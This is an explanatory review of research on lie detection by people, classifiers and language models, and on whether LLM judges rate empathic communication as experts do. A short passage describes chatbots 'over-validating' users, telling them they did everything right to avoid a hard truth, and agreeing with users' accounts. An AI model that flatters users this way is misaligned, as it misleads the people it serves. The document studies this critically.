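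Zhang and colleagues tested whether deception is simply the opposite of sincerity. They trained a system on the apology ratings and tested it on the interviews, counting an insincere-sounding answer as a lie. It scored 50.7%. A system trained on the lies and tested on the apologies scored 51.2%. Both results are close to chance, as one would expect if sounding sincere and telling the truth are separate things. However, the apologies were read from a script and the interview answers were spontaneous, and that difference alone could explain the low scores. A cleaner test is to play people recordings of known lies and truths and ask them which are which.

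### How well people detect lies

*Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) pooled 206 studies in which 24,483 people judged whether 4,435 speakers were lying. The researchers had arranged for the speakers to lie or tell the truth, usually in equal numbers. The judges did not know the speakers, had no training or equipment, and could not check facts. On average they were right 54% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. They recognised 61% of truths but only 47% of lies, because they tended to believe what they heard.

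As with facial expressions, whether people can tell lies from truths depends on the standard used. Bond and DePaulo calculate that the average difference between people's judgments of lies and of truths is larger than about 60% of the effects that social psychologists study. But a difference of that size is almost no help in deciding whether a particular person is lying.

The result matters for any software that learns from human labels. If people with average accuracy labeled 1,000 statements, half of them lies, they would call 430 statements lies, and only 235 of those (55%) would be lies. A classifier that reproduced the labels perfectly would repeat every mistake. Averaging the labels of many judges helps if their errors are random, but it doesn't remove errors that they share.

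Judges seem to share some ideas about how liars behave. Hartwig and Bond (2011), in *Why Do Lie-Catchers Fail?*, found that judgments of deception correlated at 0.59 with an impression that the speaker was incompetent. Bond and DePaulo describe a worldwide stereotype of liars as people who fidget and avoid eye contact, and found that speakers who were motivated to be believed looked more deceptive. An innocent suspect has a strong motive to be believed. Software trained on people's suspicions could therefore learn to flag anxious or inarticulate people.

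### Lie detection from text

Researchers who know which statements are lies can train a classifier on that knowledge instead of on people's impressions. Loconte, Festor and colleagues (2026), in *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection*, reviewed 25 years of attempts to do this with written or transcribed statements and combined the results of 3,653 models on 97 datasets. Average accuracy was 74.4%, adjusted to an even split of lies and truths. That is 20 points above the human average and slightly better than the about 70% that trained coders reach when they score statements by hand for features such as detail.

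Researchers established the truth in very different ways across the datasets behind this average. Only 12% of the reports used statements that researchers could fully check, such as descriptions of an object or a video. In another 38%, researchers told participants to lie or be truthful and trusted them to comply, although people often mix true details into their lies. In about a quarter, researchers inferred the truth indirectly, such as from a court's decision or the opinions of crowd workers, which raises the problem of human labels again. Accuracy was 5.7 points higher for statements that relied on participants' compliance than for fully checkable ones. Loconte and colleagues suggest that lies and truths may be more distinct when people are instructed to produce them than in real life.

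A quarter of all the reports used one collection of hotel reviews that has a more obvious flaw. Its genuine reviews came from TripAdvisor, while paid crowd workers wrote the fake ones. A classifier can therefore do well by learning how crowd workers write, even if it has learned nothing about lying.

Testing a model on a different dataset is the best protection against such shortcuts, but researchers did this for only 24% of the models. Accuracy was a modest 4.7 points lower on average, but some models failed completely. In earlier studies that Loconte and colleagues cite, models that had learned to detect false opinions dropped to chance accuracy on false statements about intentions.

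The models also made poor use of the base rate, or how common lies were. When 90% of the statements in a dataset belonged to one class, the models' average accuracy was 83.6%, while always giving the more common answer would have scored 90%.

### Voice and video

Recordings add tone, gaze and facial movement, but they are harder to collect, so researchers have relied on a few small datasets. *SVC 2026* (Zhu, Niu and colleagues, 2026) and *DecepGPT* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describe the main ones.

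| Dataset | Clips | How the truth was established | Share of lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-life Trial | 121 | Verdicts and exonerations in court cases | 50% |
| Bag-of-Lies | 325 | Participants described pictures and chose whether to lie | 50% |
| MU3D | 320 | Participants described people they liked or disliked, truthfully or falsely as instructed | 50% |
| Box of Lies | 1,049 | Guests on an American talk show described objects in a bluffing game | 82% |
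| DOLOS | 1,675 | Contestants on a British comedy show told true or false stories | 54% |
| T4-Deception | 1,695 | One contestant in three really had the identity that all three claimed | 67% |

The courtroom clips have the highest stakes but the weakest labels, because a verdict partly reflects whom the jury believed, and a guilty defendant can say many true things in a clip that lasts 28 seconds on average. The game shows have reliable labels, but the liars are performers who won't be punished for lying. Accuracy can also be misleading when lies and truths are not equally common. A program that called everyone a liar would be 82% accurate on Box of Lies.

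Even when researchers train and test a classifier on the same dataset, sound alone gives little information about whether a person is lying. *Bi-GRU Based Deception Detection using EEG Signals* (2025) reports that a classifier using only the voice was right 56% of the time on the Bag-of-Lies dataset. Adding video and eye movements raised this to 65%.

In 2026, Zhu and colleagues ran a competition to test whether systems trained on some of these datasets could detect lies in another. Eighteen teams entered. The winner reached 71% accuracy, and the next two teams reached about 57%. But those two teams had F1 scores, which count both misses and false alarms for one class, of only 8% and 11%. At that accuracy, scores so low mean that correct detections of that class made up less than 3% of all clips. The two systems probably gave nearly every clip the same label.

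The winning system measured facial movements and emotion scores, turned them into sentences, and used a language model to look for signs of mental effort and suppressed emotion. It scored 71% on unfamiliar material, well above the human average. But no other leading team came close, so the result would have to be repeated on another new dataset to show that the method works generally. The method also depends on reading emotions from faces, which is unreliable.

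Huang and colleagues want such systems to explain their verdicts so that an investigator can check them. They had GPT-4o and another model describe the visible and audible cues in each clip and explain how those cues led to a verdict, and human annotators corrected the mistakes. They then trained a new model to produce similar reports. The annotators' labels for cues and reasoning agreed with a kappa of 0.73. This is good reliability, but it isn't evidence that the cues indicate lying. An investigator who believes that liars avoid eye contact will find a report that cites averted eyes convincing.

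### Language models as lie detectors

Large language models can judge a statement without any training examples, much as people do in psychology experiments. Early results were poor. *Generative AI Are More Truth-Biased Than Humans* (Markowitz and Hancock, 2024) found that people called 59% to 64% of statements true, while the models called 67% to 99% true, depending on the model and prompt.

Markowitz and Levine (2025), in *The (in)efficacy of AI personas in deception detection experiments*, ran 12 experiments with Google's gemini-1.5-flash, varying the share of lies, the length of the statements and whether the model received sound or video. Its highest accuracy was 57.7%, for people who told the truth or lied about their feelings towards friends. It tended to rate these speakers as truthful, but it strongly tended to rate students in videos of interrogations about cheating as lying. Telling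 it to act as an FBI agent or an undergraduate did not meaningfully change its accuracy.

Models built to reason step by step have not solved the problem. *Reasoning Isn't Enough*, a 2025 study, found that they judged fewer statements truthful than other models did, but still more than people do. Several advanced models, including OpenAI's o4-mini and DeepSeek's R1, were good at recognising truthful statements but bad at recognising lies.

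One much better result may not show that models can detect lies. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Miah and colleagues, 2025) tested several models on hotel reviews, opinions about friends and the courtroom clips. Accuracy was slightly above chance on the first two and nearly 80% on the third. The courtroom clips were labelled truthful or deceptive based on trial outcomes, and some of the trials were famous, including that of Jodi Arias, whose murder conviction was widely reported. A language model may have recognised the case. Some of the truthful clips are also of exonerated prisoners talking about what happened to them, which a model could tell apart from a defendant's testimony without detecting any lie.

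Markowitz and Levine (2026), in *Theory-Guided Deception Detection*, tested whether expert knowledge would help models detect lies. They took 700 statements, half of them lies, from five published datasets: hotel reviews, opinions about friends, court testimony, and two sets of interviews with students who denied cheating in a trivia game. Four models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6, judged every statement under instructions based on each of seven theories of deception, once with relevant passages from the theory's main publications and once without. Overall accuracy was 54.6%, almost exactly the human average, and the passages made no difference.

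The theories did change how often the models judged statements to be true. When prompted with truth-default theory, which holds that people are mostly honest and mostly believe each other, the models called 88% of the 700 statements true. When prompted with the verifiability approach, which treats a lack of checkable details as a sign of lying, they called only 32% of the same statements true. The verdicts of a lie detector built on one of these prompts would depend more on the prompt than on the speakers.

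Results also varied between datasets, even though the models had not been trained on any of them for this task. On the cheating interviews, accuracy ranged from about 30% to 73% depending on the theory. The low figure is much worse than guessing, which means that the models relied on cues that led them to the wrong answer. Newer models might do better on statements that contain contradictions or facts they can check. It is less clear that they would do better on a short statement about liking a friend, which may contain no sign of whether the speaker is sincere.

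### Are machines better than people?

Loconte and colleagues argue that trained text classifiers are the best available method. People are poor at detecting lies but often confident that they are good at it. Careful hand-coding works better but takes too long to use on thousands of statements. A classifier that is right 74% of the time looks like a clear improvement on both, and a critic who prefers an interviewer's intuition is choosing a worse method.

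This is a strong argument, but the 20-point lead comes from an unequal comparison. The classifiers were trained on labelled lies and truths, usually from the same dataset they were tested on, whereas Bond and DePaulo excluded studies that trained their judges. Language models given no examples did about as well as people. Much of the classifiers' advantage may therefore come from the examples, which a border agency or an employer would rarely have. To get them, it would need many statements from its own interviews and independent proof of which were lies.

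Lies are also rarer in most settings than in experiments. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 insurance claims contain a lie, and that a classifier correctly identifies 74.4% of both lies and truths. It will flag about 280 claims, of which 37, or 13%, will be dishonest and the other 87% honest. An unaided person with average accuracy would flag about 394 claims, of which 24, or 6%, would be dishonest, about half the classifier's share.

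How many false alarms are acceptable depends on how the result is used. A website that holds back suspicious reviews for a second look can tolerate many, but a police force that treats a flag as evidence against a suspect can't. Having a person confirm the result doesn't necessarily help. Loconte and colleagues cite experiments in which human involvement made an accurate lie-detection model less accurate, and others in which people relied too heavily on the software.

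## Whose rating of empathy counts?

Experimenters can test ratings of sincerity with staged lies, because they know who is lying, but empathy has no equivalent test. The person who offers empathy, the person who receives it and a stranger listening to a recording often rate it differently, so anyone who builds software to score empathy must choose whose ratings it will imitate.

### What people mean by empathy

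In *Empathy* (2016), Cuff and colleagues compared 43 definitions of empathy. The definitions differed on basic matters such as whether empathy is a feeling or a kind of understanding, and whether it has to show in behaviour.

*Empathy Regulation in Clinical Science* (Nook and Zaki, 2026) divides empathy into three processes. When Maria writes to Tom after his father's death, she might feel some of his grief (affect sharing), work out what he is feeling (mentalizing), or want him to feel better (empathic concern). These processes usually occur together. In a study the paper cites, people reported on moments of empathy during their day, and 75% of those moments involved all three. But one can occur without another, as when a therapist understands a client's panic without panicking.

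Maria could do all of this without writing to Tom. A fourth meaning is empathic communication, which uses words that acknowledge a person's feelings and experience so that the person feels understood. Each meaning has its own usual measure.

| Meaning of "empathy" | Usual measure | Whose judgment it relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing a feeling | Questionnaire about how easily one catches other people's moods | The empathizer's |
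| Understanding a feeling | Empathic accuracy task: one person guesses what another felt | The other person's, since their own account shows whether the guess was right |
| Concern | Questionnaire about caring how other people fare | The empathizer's |
| Communicating empathy | Codebook applied to a recording or transcript | A trained observer's |
| Communicating empathy | Questionnaire about whether the speaker understood | The recipient's |

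Many questionnaires ask people how well they understand others, so "empathy" can refer to an ability in one study and to people's opinion of their own ability in another. The psychologist Judith Hall thinks the word is too vague and that people should often name the specific behaviour or skill they mean instead. If a company advertised software for detecting "replies that acknowledge a feeling", a customer could check that claim.

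### How weakly the measures agree

People who describe themselves as good at understanding others are hardly any better at it than people who don't. In *Are self-report cognitive empathy ratings valid proxies for cognitive empathy ability?* (2019), Murphy and Lilienfeld pooled 85 studies with 14,327 participants and found that self-ratings of this ability accounted for about 1% of the variation in performance on tests of it. Questionnaires about sharing other people's feelings predicted performance about equally well, so there was also no evidence that the ability questionnaires measure understanding others as distinct from sharing their feelings.

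That average might have hidden stronger links, because earlier studies often combined simple tasks, such as naming the expression on a face, with harder ones, such as inferring someone's thoughts. Sunahara, Rosenfield and colleagues separated the two kinds of task in three studies with 2,376 participants and still found little connection between self-reported empathy and performance (*Revisiting the Association Between Self-Reported Empathy and Behavioral Assessments of Social Cognition*, 2022). How easily people recognised their own emotions predicted their performance better. One explanation the researchers discuss is that people answer questions about their usual behaviour from general beliefs about themselves, while a task captures what they do on one occasion. The tasks may also be flawed if they rely on posed expressions.

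Doctors' ratings of their own empathy are a poor guide to what patients experience. *Physicians' self-assessed empathy levels do not correlate with patients' assessments* compared 51 physicians' answers on two questionnaires with ratings from 945 of their patients. Only one of the 18 correlations was statistically significant (0.30), and about one in 20 would be significant by chance alone. *Investigating the relation between self-assessment and patients' assessments of physicians-in-training empathy* found one weak correlation (0.24) among trainees in Brazilian hospitals, but it involved a different part of the questionnaire from the correlation in the first study.

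*Patients' and Clinicians' Perceptions of Clinician-Expressed Empathy in Advanced Cancer Consultations* found a correlation of 0.12 between patients' and clinicians' ratings of the clinicians' empathy in the same consultations. Patients rated their clinicians 85 on average, while clinicians rated themselves 62. Only the patients' ratings were related to the patients' anxiety and satisfaction afterwards.

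A role-play experiment suggests that therapists can feel more empathic without their clients noticing. *Interpersonal Synchrony During a Client–Therapist Role-Play Interaction* compared conversations focused on the client's emotions with ones focused on solutions. Therapists rated their own empathy higher in the emotional conversations, but clients' ratings of the therapists' empathy barely differed between the two.

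Observers' ratings come somewhat closer to recipients' ratings. Elliott, Bohart and colleagues (2011), in *Empathy*, report that observers' ratings of taped therapy sessions correlate "only moderately" with clients' ratings. They don't find this surprising, because the instruments are meant to measure different things: what the therapist feels, what the therapist expresses and what the client receives.

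### Which ratings predict whether therapy works

The best-studied outside criterion for these ratings is whether psychotherapy clients get better. Elliott, Bohart and colleagues (2018), in *Therapist empathy and client outcome*, pooled 82 samples with 6,138 clients. The correlation between therapist empathy and outcome averaged 0.28 (95% confidence interval 0.23 to 0.33), so empathy ratings and outcomes shared about 8% of their variation. If both follow a bell curve, a client whose therapist was rated above average has about a 59% chance of an above-average outcome. The link generally held across types of therapy and problem, though its strength varied considerably between studies.

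Ratings by clients, observers and therapists all predicted outcome better than measures of empathic accuracy did. Clients' ratings predicted it best, according to a summary on the website Mad in America. The 2011 edition of the meta-analysis, which covered 59 samples and 3,599 clients, gives a figure for each kind of measure.

| Measure of the therapist's empathy | Average correlation with outcome | Sets of results |
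|---|---|---|
| Client's rating | 0.32 | 38 |
| Observer's rating | 0.25 | 27 |
| Therapist's own rating | 0.20 | 11 |
| Empathic accuracy | 0.08 | 5 |

The differences between clients, observers and therapists were not statistically significant. Clients also had an advantage unrelated to insight into their therapists, because some of the outcomes were clients' own reports of improvement or satisfaction, and a contented client is likely to rate everything highly. Clients who have recovered may also remember their therapists as more understanding than they seemed at the time.

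Clients' ratings of empathy are also hard to separate from their ratings of other good qualities. Elliott and colleagues cite an early review, mostly of studies using one popular questionnaire, in which empathy correlated 0.62 with the therapist's genuineness and 0.53 with the therapist's positive regard for the client. This looks like the halo effect in the schoolchildren's ratings of honesty and courtesy.

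Cooper, Saxon and colleagues (2025), in *Therapist Interpersonal Skills and Outcomes for Young People*, reduced the problem of hindsight by relating teenagers' ratings of their school counsellors to later improvement. Ratings of four qualities, including empathy, together explained only about 3% of the change, and genuineness was the best predictor. They also describe a 1968 study in which observers' ratings of counsellors' genuineness correlated 0.88 with how much young clients changed, while the clients' own ratings correlated 0.01. A correlation of 0.88 is too high to take at face value, but recipients are not always the better judges.

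The poor result for empathic accuracy may have more to do with how researchers measured it. Therapists typically filled in a personality or symptom questionnaire as they thought the client would, and a therapist can do that well while missing what the client feels at a given moment. *Therapists' Empathic Accuracy Toward Their Clients' Emotions* (2019) examined the emotions of 93 clients during sessions with 62 therapists. When therapists misjudged their clients' positive emotions, the clients tended to report more symptoms at the next session.

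### Counting empathic replies

A result about therapists' empathic reflections is more worrying for software. These are replies meant to show that the therapist has understood the client. In one example, a client called Mark says he feels lost and no longer knows himself, and his therapist replies, "Totally lost, like, 'Where did Mark go?'" Trained coders can identify such replies reliably, and a language model could easily count them.

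Elliott, Bohart and colleagues (2023), in *Empathic reflections by themselves are not effective*, pooled 43 samples with 2,710 clients. The correlation between therapists' use of reflections and outcomes was about 0.02, and it was close to zero whether the outcome was measured in the client's next words, over the session or over the whole treatment.

Elliott and colleagues think that reflections work only when the therapist times them well and adjusts them to the client's reaction. They describe a session in which a therapist guessed that a client's feelings of failure came from self-criticism. The client, Paula, said nothing at first, sighed deeply, stayed silent for almost nine more seconds and then said no. A coder counting reflections would have included this one, and a coder judging the quality of the reply without seeing Paula's reaction might have given it a high score.

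Another possible explanation for the zero is that therapists use more reflections with clients who are struggling, which would hide some of the benefit. Even then, a count of reflections would be a poor measure of how well a therapist was doing.

Outcome is an imperfect criterion too, because more empathy isn't always better for the client. In exposure therapy, clients repeatedly face what they fear until they learn they can cope. A therapist who shares too much of the client's anxiety may offer reassurance too soon. Nook and Zaki cite several studies in which therapists who reported more empathy delivered exposure therapy less well. An accurate measure of how much therapists share their clients' feelings might therefore predict worse outcomes in exposure therapy, and a developer would be wrong to reject it for that reason.

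### The first automated systems

The early systems for scoring empathy were trained on recordings of motivational interviewing, a style of counselling common in treating alcohol and drug problems. The counsellor tries to draw out the client's own reasons for changing. Researchers already paid trained coders to listen to sessions and check that counsellors were following the method, so they had recordings rated for empathy.

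In *Rate My Therapist* (2015), Xiao, Imel and colleagues used 200 of these sessions. Speech recognition software transcribed the recordings, and a statistical model predicted each counsellor's empathy rating from the words. Its predictions correlated 0.65 with the human ratings. The same group also tried to predict empathy ratings from counsellors' pitch and loudness. In both projects, the human ratings came from observers.

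Sharma and colleagues' forum classifier scores emotional reactions, interpretations and explorations, the three components of EPITOME, a scheme they published in 2020. Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, trace these components to a coding manual for motivational interviewing. Observers again supplied the labels, but the freelancers had less evidence than a coder listening to a counselling session, who can hear whether the client says "Yes, that's it" or goes quiet.

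Language models can now apply the same scheme to whole archives. In *Modeling of Therapist-Client Dynamics in Psychotherapy Using LLM-Based Assessments*, Chen, Swartz and colleagues (2026) scored transcripts of 1,573 therapy sessions and checked a sample of the scores against labels from trained university students. Clients revealed slightly more about themselves after replies that scored higher for empathy (coefficient 0.086), but a language model had also scored how much the clients revealed. Comparing the scores with the students' labels could show that the model read transcripts as the students did, but not that the clients felt understood.

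A system that learns only from observers will usually know less about recipients than the observers do. Suppose that observers' ratings correlate 0.40 with recipients' ratings, and that a system's scores correlate 0.65 with the observers' ratings. If the system's errors have nothing to do with how recipients felt, its scores will correlate with recipients' ratings at only

0.65 × 0.40 = 0.26.

Improving the system's agreement with observers to a perfect 1 would raise this to 0.40 and no further.

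### Can an observer speak for the recipient?

There are still good reasons to use observers. Their ratings predicted the results of therapy almost as well as clients' did. Observers can apply one standard to every conversation, whereas recipients' ratings also depend on their expectations and the kind of problem they brought, as *Professionalism and Empathy Assessment in Undergraduate Medical Students* points out. Recipients' ratings can also be so high that they hardly distinguish one clinician from another, which may be a problem when the average is 85 out of 100. And it is hard to ask people in distress, like the forum users, for ratings. A clinic that wants to know whether its trainees acknowledge clients' feelings could reasonably rely on a trained observer, or on software that imitates one.

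But if the claim is that people *feel* understood, the observer is guessing. Observers and clients may be measuring different things, even though their ratings correlate similarly with outcome. If one rating correlates 0.32 with outcome and the other 0.25, the correlation between the two ratings could mathematically be anything from −0.84 to almost 1. For example, observers might be noticing the therapist's skill while clients respond to the therapist's kindness, both of which might improve outcomes.

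Recipients also want different things. *Proxy patients' perceptions of genetic counselor empathy responses* describes earlier research that found four styles of empathy among those therapy clients perceive. Some clients feel empathy when the therapist understands them accurately, some when the therapist shares their emotional state, some when the therapist is supportive and attentive, and some when the therapist talks about his or her own experiences. Yet one of the rubrics that Kumar and colleagues test measures how far supporters shift the focus to themselves, and counts this as a fault. That rubric could give a lower score to a woman who tells a widower about losing her own husband, even if this makes him feel understood.

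Another rubric in Kumar and colleagues' study asks annotators how understood they think the person sharing a problem would feel. That is closer to what a user of the software may want to know, but the answer still comes from an annotator rather than from that person. The annotators are in effect doing an empathic accuracy task, so researchers can score their answers by asking the person who received the reply how understood they felt.

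A developer could compare observers' guesses with recipients' answers for a few hundred conversations before labelling thousands more. If they closely matched, observers could label the rest. Otherwise, the developer would need to train the system on recipients' ratings, and probably give it some information about each recipient, since the same reply can comfort one person and annoy another.

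## How closely do LLM judges agree with experts on empathy?

Trained observers are expensive. In *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?*, Badawi, Rahimi and colleagues (2026) had three experts with psychiatric training rate ten replies to each of 1,000 messages from mental health conversations. Reviewing each set of ten took five to ten minutes, or roughly 80 to 170 hours in total. An LLM judge can produce as many ratings for much less money, but it can replace the experts only if its ratings match theirs.

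Kumar and colleagues (*Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2026) tested how closely LLM judges agree with experts on empathy, using 200 text conversations in which one person shares a problem and another tries to help.

### Two hundred conversations and 21 questions

The researchers took 50 conversations from each of four datasets. Each dataset has its own framework, a set of questions that raters answer about the supporter's replies. Empathetic Dialogues, a set of short chats between paid online workers, has three questions, only one of them about empathy. EPITOME, which Sharma and colleagues developed for mental health forums, also has three. Perceived Empathy has nine, most of them about how a reply would make its recipient feel, such as "understood", "seen" or "cared for". Lend an Ear, the researchers' own framework, has six. They cover the supporter's good and bad habits in four-minute chats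 where software plays someone with a problem at work.

Three of the paper's authors, all communication scholars, acted as the experts and each gave 1,050 ratings. The researchers compared the experts' ratings with those of crowdworkers (paid online workers with little or no training) and of three models: Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

Weighted kappa between pairs of experts ranged from 0.11 to 0.84, with a median of 0.58. Gemini, the model used for the main results, had a median kappa of 0.60 with the median of the three experts' ratings across the 21 questions. For the crowdworkers, the median was 0.33. (The paper's discussion gives 0.20, but the median of the figures for the 21 questions is 0.33.) Crowdworkers were also more generous than the experts on 18 of the 21 questions.

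Some of Gemini's lead may come from its prompt, which included information about the experts' standard that most of the crowdworkers lacked. The prompt contained a long guide to empathic communication, which recommends open-ended questions and warns against unsolicited advice, and three expert-scored conversations from each dataset. This doesn't matter to a clinic that wants ratings like the experts', since it can write a similar prompt, but the crowdworkers might have done better with the same guide.

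Kumar and colleagues argue that a judge's score means little until we know how well experts agree on the same question. Researchers often treat the experts' median rating as the right answer and report an F1 score, which combines misses and false alarms. On that measure, the experts averaged 63.9 out of 100 on EPITOME and 32.0 on Perceived Empathy. But by weighted kappa, they agreed more on Perceived Empathy (0.60 on average) than on EPITOME (0.46). Their F1 scores were lower on Perceived Empathy because it has a seven-point scale, while EPITOME has a three-point one, and F1 counts a near miss as a complete error.

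Turning a long scale into a yes-or-no question makes the score easy to manipulate. For one expert and the crowdworkers, F1 on whether a reply would make someone feel "accepted" ranged from 45 to 94.7, depending on the cutoff the researchers used for "yes".

### Which questions work

The median hides large differences between questions.

| Question | Framework | Between experts | Experts and Gemini | Experts and crowd |
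|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practical advice | Perceived Empathy | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.34 |
| Explorations | EPITOME | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| Encouraging elaboration | Lend an Ear | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.43 |
| Advice giving | Lend an Ear | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.33 |
| Understood | Perceived Empathy | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.20 |
| Emotional reactions | EPITOME | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Empathy | Empathetic Dialogues | 0.53 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
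| Dismissing emotions | Lend an Ear | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| Demonstrating understanding | Lend an Ear | 0.43 | 0.59 | 0.14 |
| Interpretations | EPITOME | 0.29 | 0.59 | 0.37 |

The top four rows are about advice and questions, which a rater can identify from a sentence that offers advice or ends in a question mark. "Interpretations" is about whether a reply communicates an understanding of the other person's feelings and experiences, and no single word is enough to show that.

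Some of the disagreement about interpretations comes from unclear definitions. In one Reddit reply, a volunteer wrote "I reconnected with an old friend", and the freelancer who labelled the reply cited this line as a strong interpretation. The experts rated the interpretation as weak and cited a different line, "Being alone is difficult". Kumar and colleagues suggest that crowdworkers lacked nuance or paid too little attention to context. But under the EPITOME instructions that Chen and colleagues gave their models for scoring therapy transcripts, relating a similar personal experience counts as a strong interpretation. The freelancer may have been following the codebook more closely than the experts, who had only a brief overview of it.

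Gemini generally agreed more with the experts on questions where the experts agreed more with each other (the two sets of kappas correlated at 0.67). In Kellogg Insight's *Can AI Help Humans with Empathy?* (2026), Matthew Groh, one of the researchers, concludes that LLM judges "are only as reliable as the framework is". But a clear framework doesn't guarantee a reliable judge. The experts agreed moderately on whether a supporter had dismissed the other person's emotions, but Gemini's ratings hardly matched theirs. In the paper's supplement, none of the three models reached a kappa above 0.14 on this question with either of two prompting styles. Dismissive replies may be rare, and kappa is lower when ratings cluster at one end of the scale, but the experts reached 0.49 on the same conversations. A company that used these models to check its helpline for dismissive replies would get poor results.

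The models also agreed poorly with the experts on the most straightforward question, whether the replies showed an understanding of the person's feelings. Gemini's agreement with the experts was 0.35, compared with 0.53 among the experts themselves.

Experts may also rely on surface features, such as open questions. *StoryMI* (2026) used several language models to generate practice therapy conversations and had human experts rate them. The two models whose therapists asked the highest share of open questions (92% and 95%) received the highest empathy ratings, 4.97 and 4.95 out of 5. Models with shares of 7% and 12% received lower ratings. The models differ in other ways, so the questions may not be the reason. But if experts and LLM judges both reward open questions, they will agree with each other whether or not the questions help anyone. Researchers can test whether raters reward surface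 features by editing a reply so that only those features change.

### Agreeing with experts better than they agree with each other

In Northwestern University's *What chatbots can teach humans about empathy* (2026), Groh also warns of "over-validation", as when a chatbot tells someone "You did everything right" to avoid a hard truth. None of the 21 questions covers this, so a reply that agrees with a user's mistaken view of events could score high on validation.

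In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) used a rubric that separates comfort from agreement. They collected about 9,000 replies by GPT-5.6 to Reddit posts from people who were venting or wanted advice. Two newer judges, Qwen3.8-Max and Claude Sonnet 5, scored the replies on nine behaviours, which the researchers sorted into three groups by statistical analysis. "Soothe" covers comfort, "Reframe" covers offering another view of the situation, and "Endorse" is mostly agreeing with the user about what happened and who was in the wrong. Two annotators from a counselling programme rated 60 of the replies.

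On Soothe, the expert annotators agreed with each other at 0.80, while the judges agreed with the annotators' average at 0.67 and 0.72. On Endorse, the annotators agreed with each other at only 0.40, but the judges agreed with their average at 0.63 and 0.65. Chi and colleagues point out that averaging two people's ratings removes some of each person's individual errors, which makes the average easier to agree with than either person. They therefore reject the conclusion that the judges were better than the annotators at recognising endorsement.

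Averaging affects Kumar and colleagues' main result as well, since they compared the experts in pairs but compared Gemini with the median of all three. Suppose that any two experts agree at 0.58, that their errors are unrelated, and that kappa behaves like a correlation and the median like an average. A fourth expert, exactly as good as the others, would then agree with the panel at

0.58 × √(3 / (1 + 2 × 0.58)) ≈ 0.68.

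Gemini scored 0.60. On the same assumptions, its agreement with a single expert would be about 0.51, somewhat below the experts' 0.58. The supplement also gives lower figures than the main paper. With the same type of prompt, the medians across the 21 questions are 0.53 for Gemini, 0.52 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 0.40 for GPT-4o. "Nearly as good as an expert" therefore fairly describes the best models in the study but overstates GPT-4o's agreement with experts.

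A fairer method is to leave out one expert at a time and compare that person with the rest of the panel. *Multi-Objective Alignment of Language Models for Personalized Psychotherapy* (2026) does this with clinicians choosing between chatbot replies. Its judge did as well as or better than individual clinicians at picking the better reply overall, and came reasonably close to them at picking the safer one.

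We learn little from even a fair comparison if the experts hardly agree. On EPITOME's interpretations, two of the three experts agreed with each other at 0.62, while the third agreed with them at only 0.26 and 0.29. The median of three ratings works like a majority vote, so it mostly followed the two who agreed. Gemini's score of 0.59 shows that it rated replies much as those two did. The third expert could still be right about what counts as understanding, and a different panel might have had a different majority.

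The expert ratings used as a benchmark can also be only moderately reliable. *TherapyGym* (2026) reports that its judge's ratings of 11 therapy skills correlated 0.56 on average with those of human experts, close to the reliability of 0.59 that a 1986 study of the same rating scale found for human raters. A reliability of 0.59 means that about 41% of the variation in scores comes from something other than differences between therapists. A trainee who scored badly on such a scale would therefore have good reason to ask for a second opinion, even if the judge matched the experts perfectly.

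Experts can often agree more closely after practising together. Communication researchers usually train on a framework until they reach an agreed standard. Kumar and colleagues' three experts had not done this, so the paper describes their agreement as a lower limit. Coders trained on a related scheme have reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.73. An LLM judge that matches the agreement between untrained experts might therefore fall well short of a trained team.

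### One impression under several names

Frameworks with many questions look more informative than frameworks with one. But a rater who likes a reply may give it high marks on everything. Kumar and colleagues checked for this with the variance inflation factor (VIF), which measures how well the answers to the other questions predict the answer to a given question:

VIF = 1 / (1 − R²)

R² is the share of the variation in one question's ratings that the other questions account for. The VIF is 1 if they account for none of it and 10 if they account for 90%. A VIF of 10 is a common threshold for serious overlap, or "multicollinearity".

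The experts' ratings exceeded 10 on all three questions in Empathetic Dialogues and on eight of the nine in Perceived Empathy. So once an expert had rated how understood, validated and accepted a reply would make someone feel, the rating for "seen" added almost no information. The experts may have formed one general impression of each reply and reported it several times (a halo effect). Or replies that make people feel seen may nearly always make them feel accepted too. In either case, a company that reports separate scores for "seen" and "accepted" tells its customers little more than it would with one score.

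These eleven questions also make up more than half of the 21, so the study's headline figures count the same impressions repeatedly. But the result holds without them. On the nine questions in EPITOME and Lend an Ear, the median kappa is 0.64 for Gemini and 0.53 for the experts.

Questions about different behaviours are easier to keep apart. When Chen and colleagues analysed about 120,000 scored therapist replies, the scores for interpretations, reflections and emotional reactions tended to rise and fall together, but those for explorations varied separately. Chi and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.04) between Endorse and Soothe. This is discriminant evidence, and is useful in practice because a reply can comfort someone without agreeing that his sister is to blame. But LLM judges produced the scores in both projects, so the separation also depends on how the judges interpreted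 their instructions.

### Judges on therapy transcripts

Chen and colleagues tested judges on real therapy instead of chats between strangers. Their main judge, an older and cheaper model called GPT-4o-mini, scored each of the therapist's turns using some of the preceding dialogue as context. The comparison ratings came from students who had studied psychology and attended training workshops. For each aspect of empathy, three students rated 50 of the therapists' turns.

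The researchers reported agreement as an intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the things rated. The students and the judge had an ICC of 0.75 for interpretations (compared with 0.76 among the students themselves), 0.73 for explorations (0.83), 0.66 for reflections (0.65) and 0.60 for emotional reactions (0.63).

Interpretations, which had the second-lowest agreement of the 21 questions among Kumar and colleagues' experts, thus seem to be one of the best items here. Much of the difference is statistical. Chen and colleagues used a version of the ICC that gives the reliability of several raters' average, which is higher than the reliability of one rater. For a single student, the standard conversion gives

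0.763 / (3 − 2 × 0.763) ≈ 0.52.

The three pairs of experts averaged 0.39 on interpretations, so the students still did better, but by much less than comparing 0.76 with 0.29 suggests. The workshops probably helped, and the differences between therapists' replies and those of volunteers on Reddit may have helped too.

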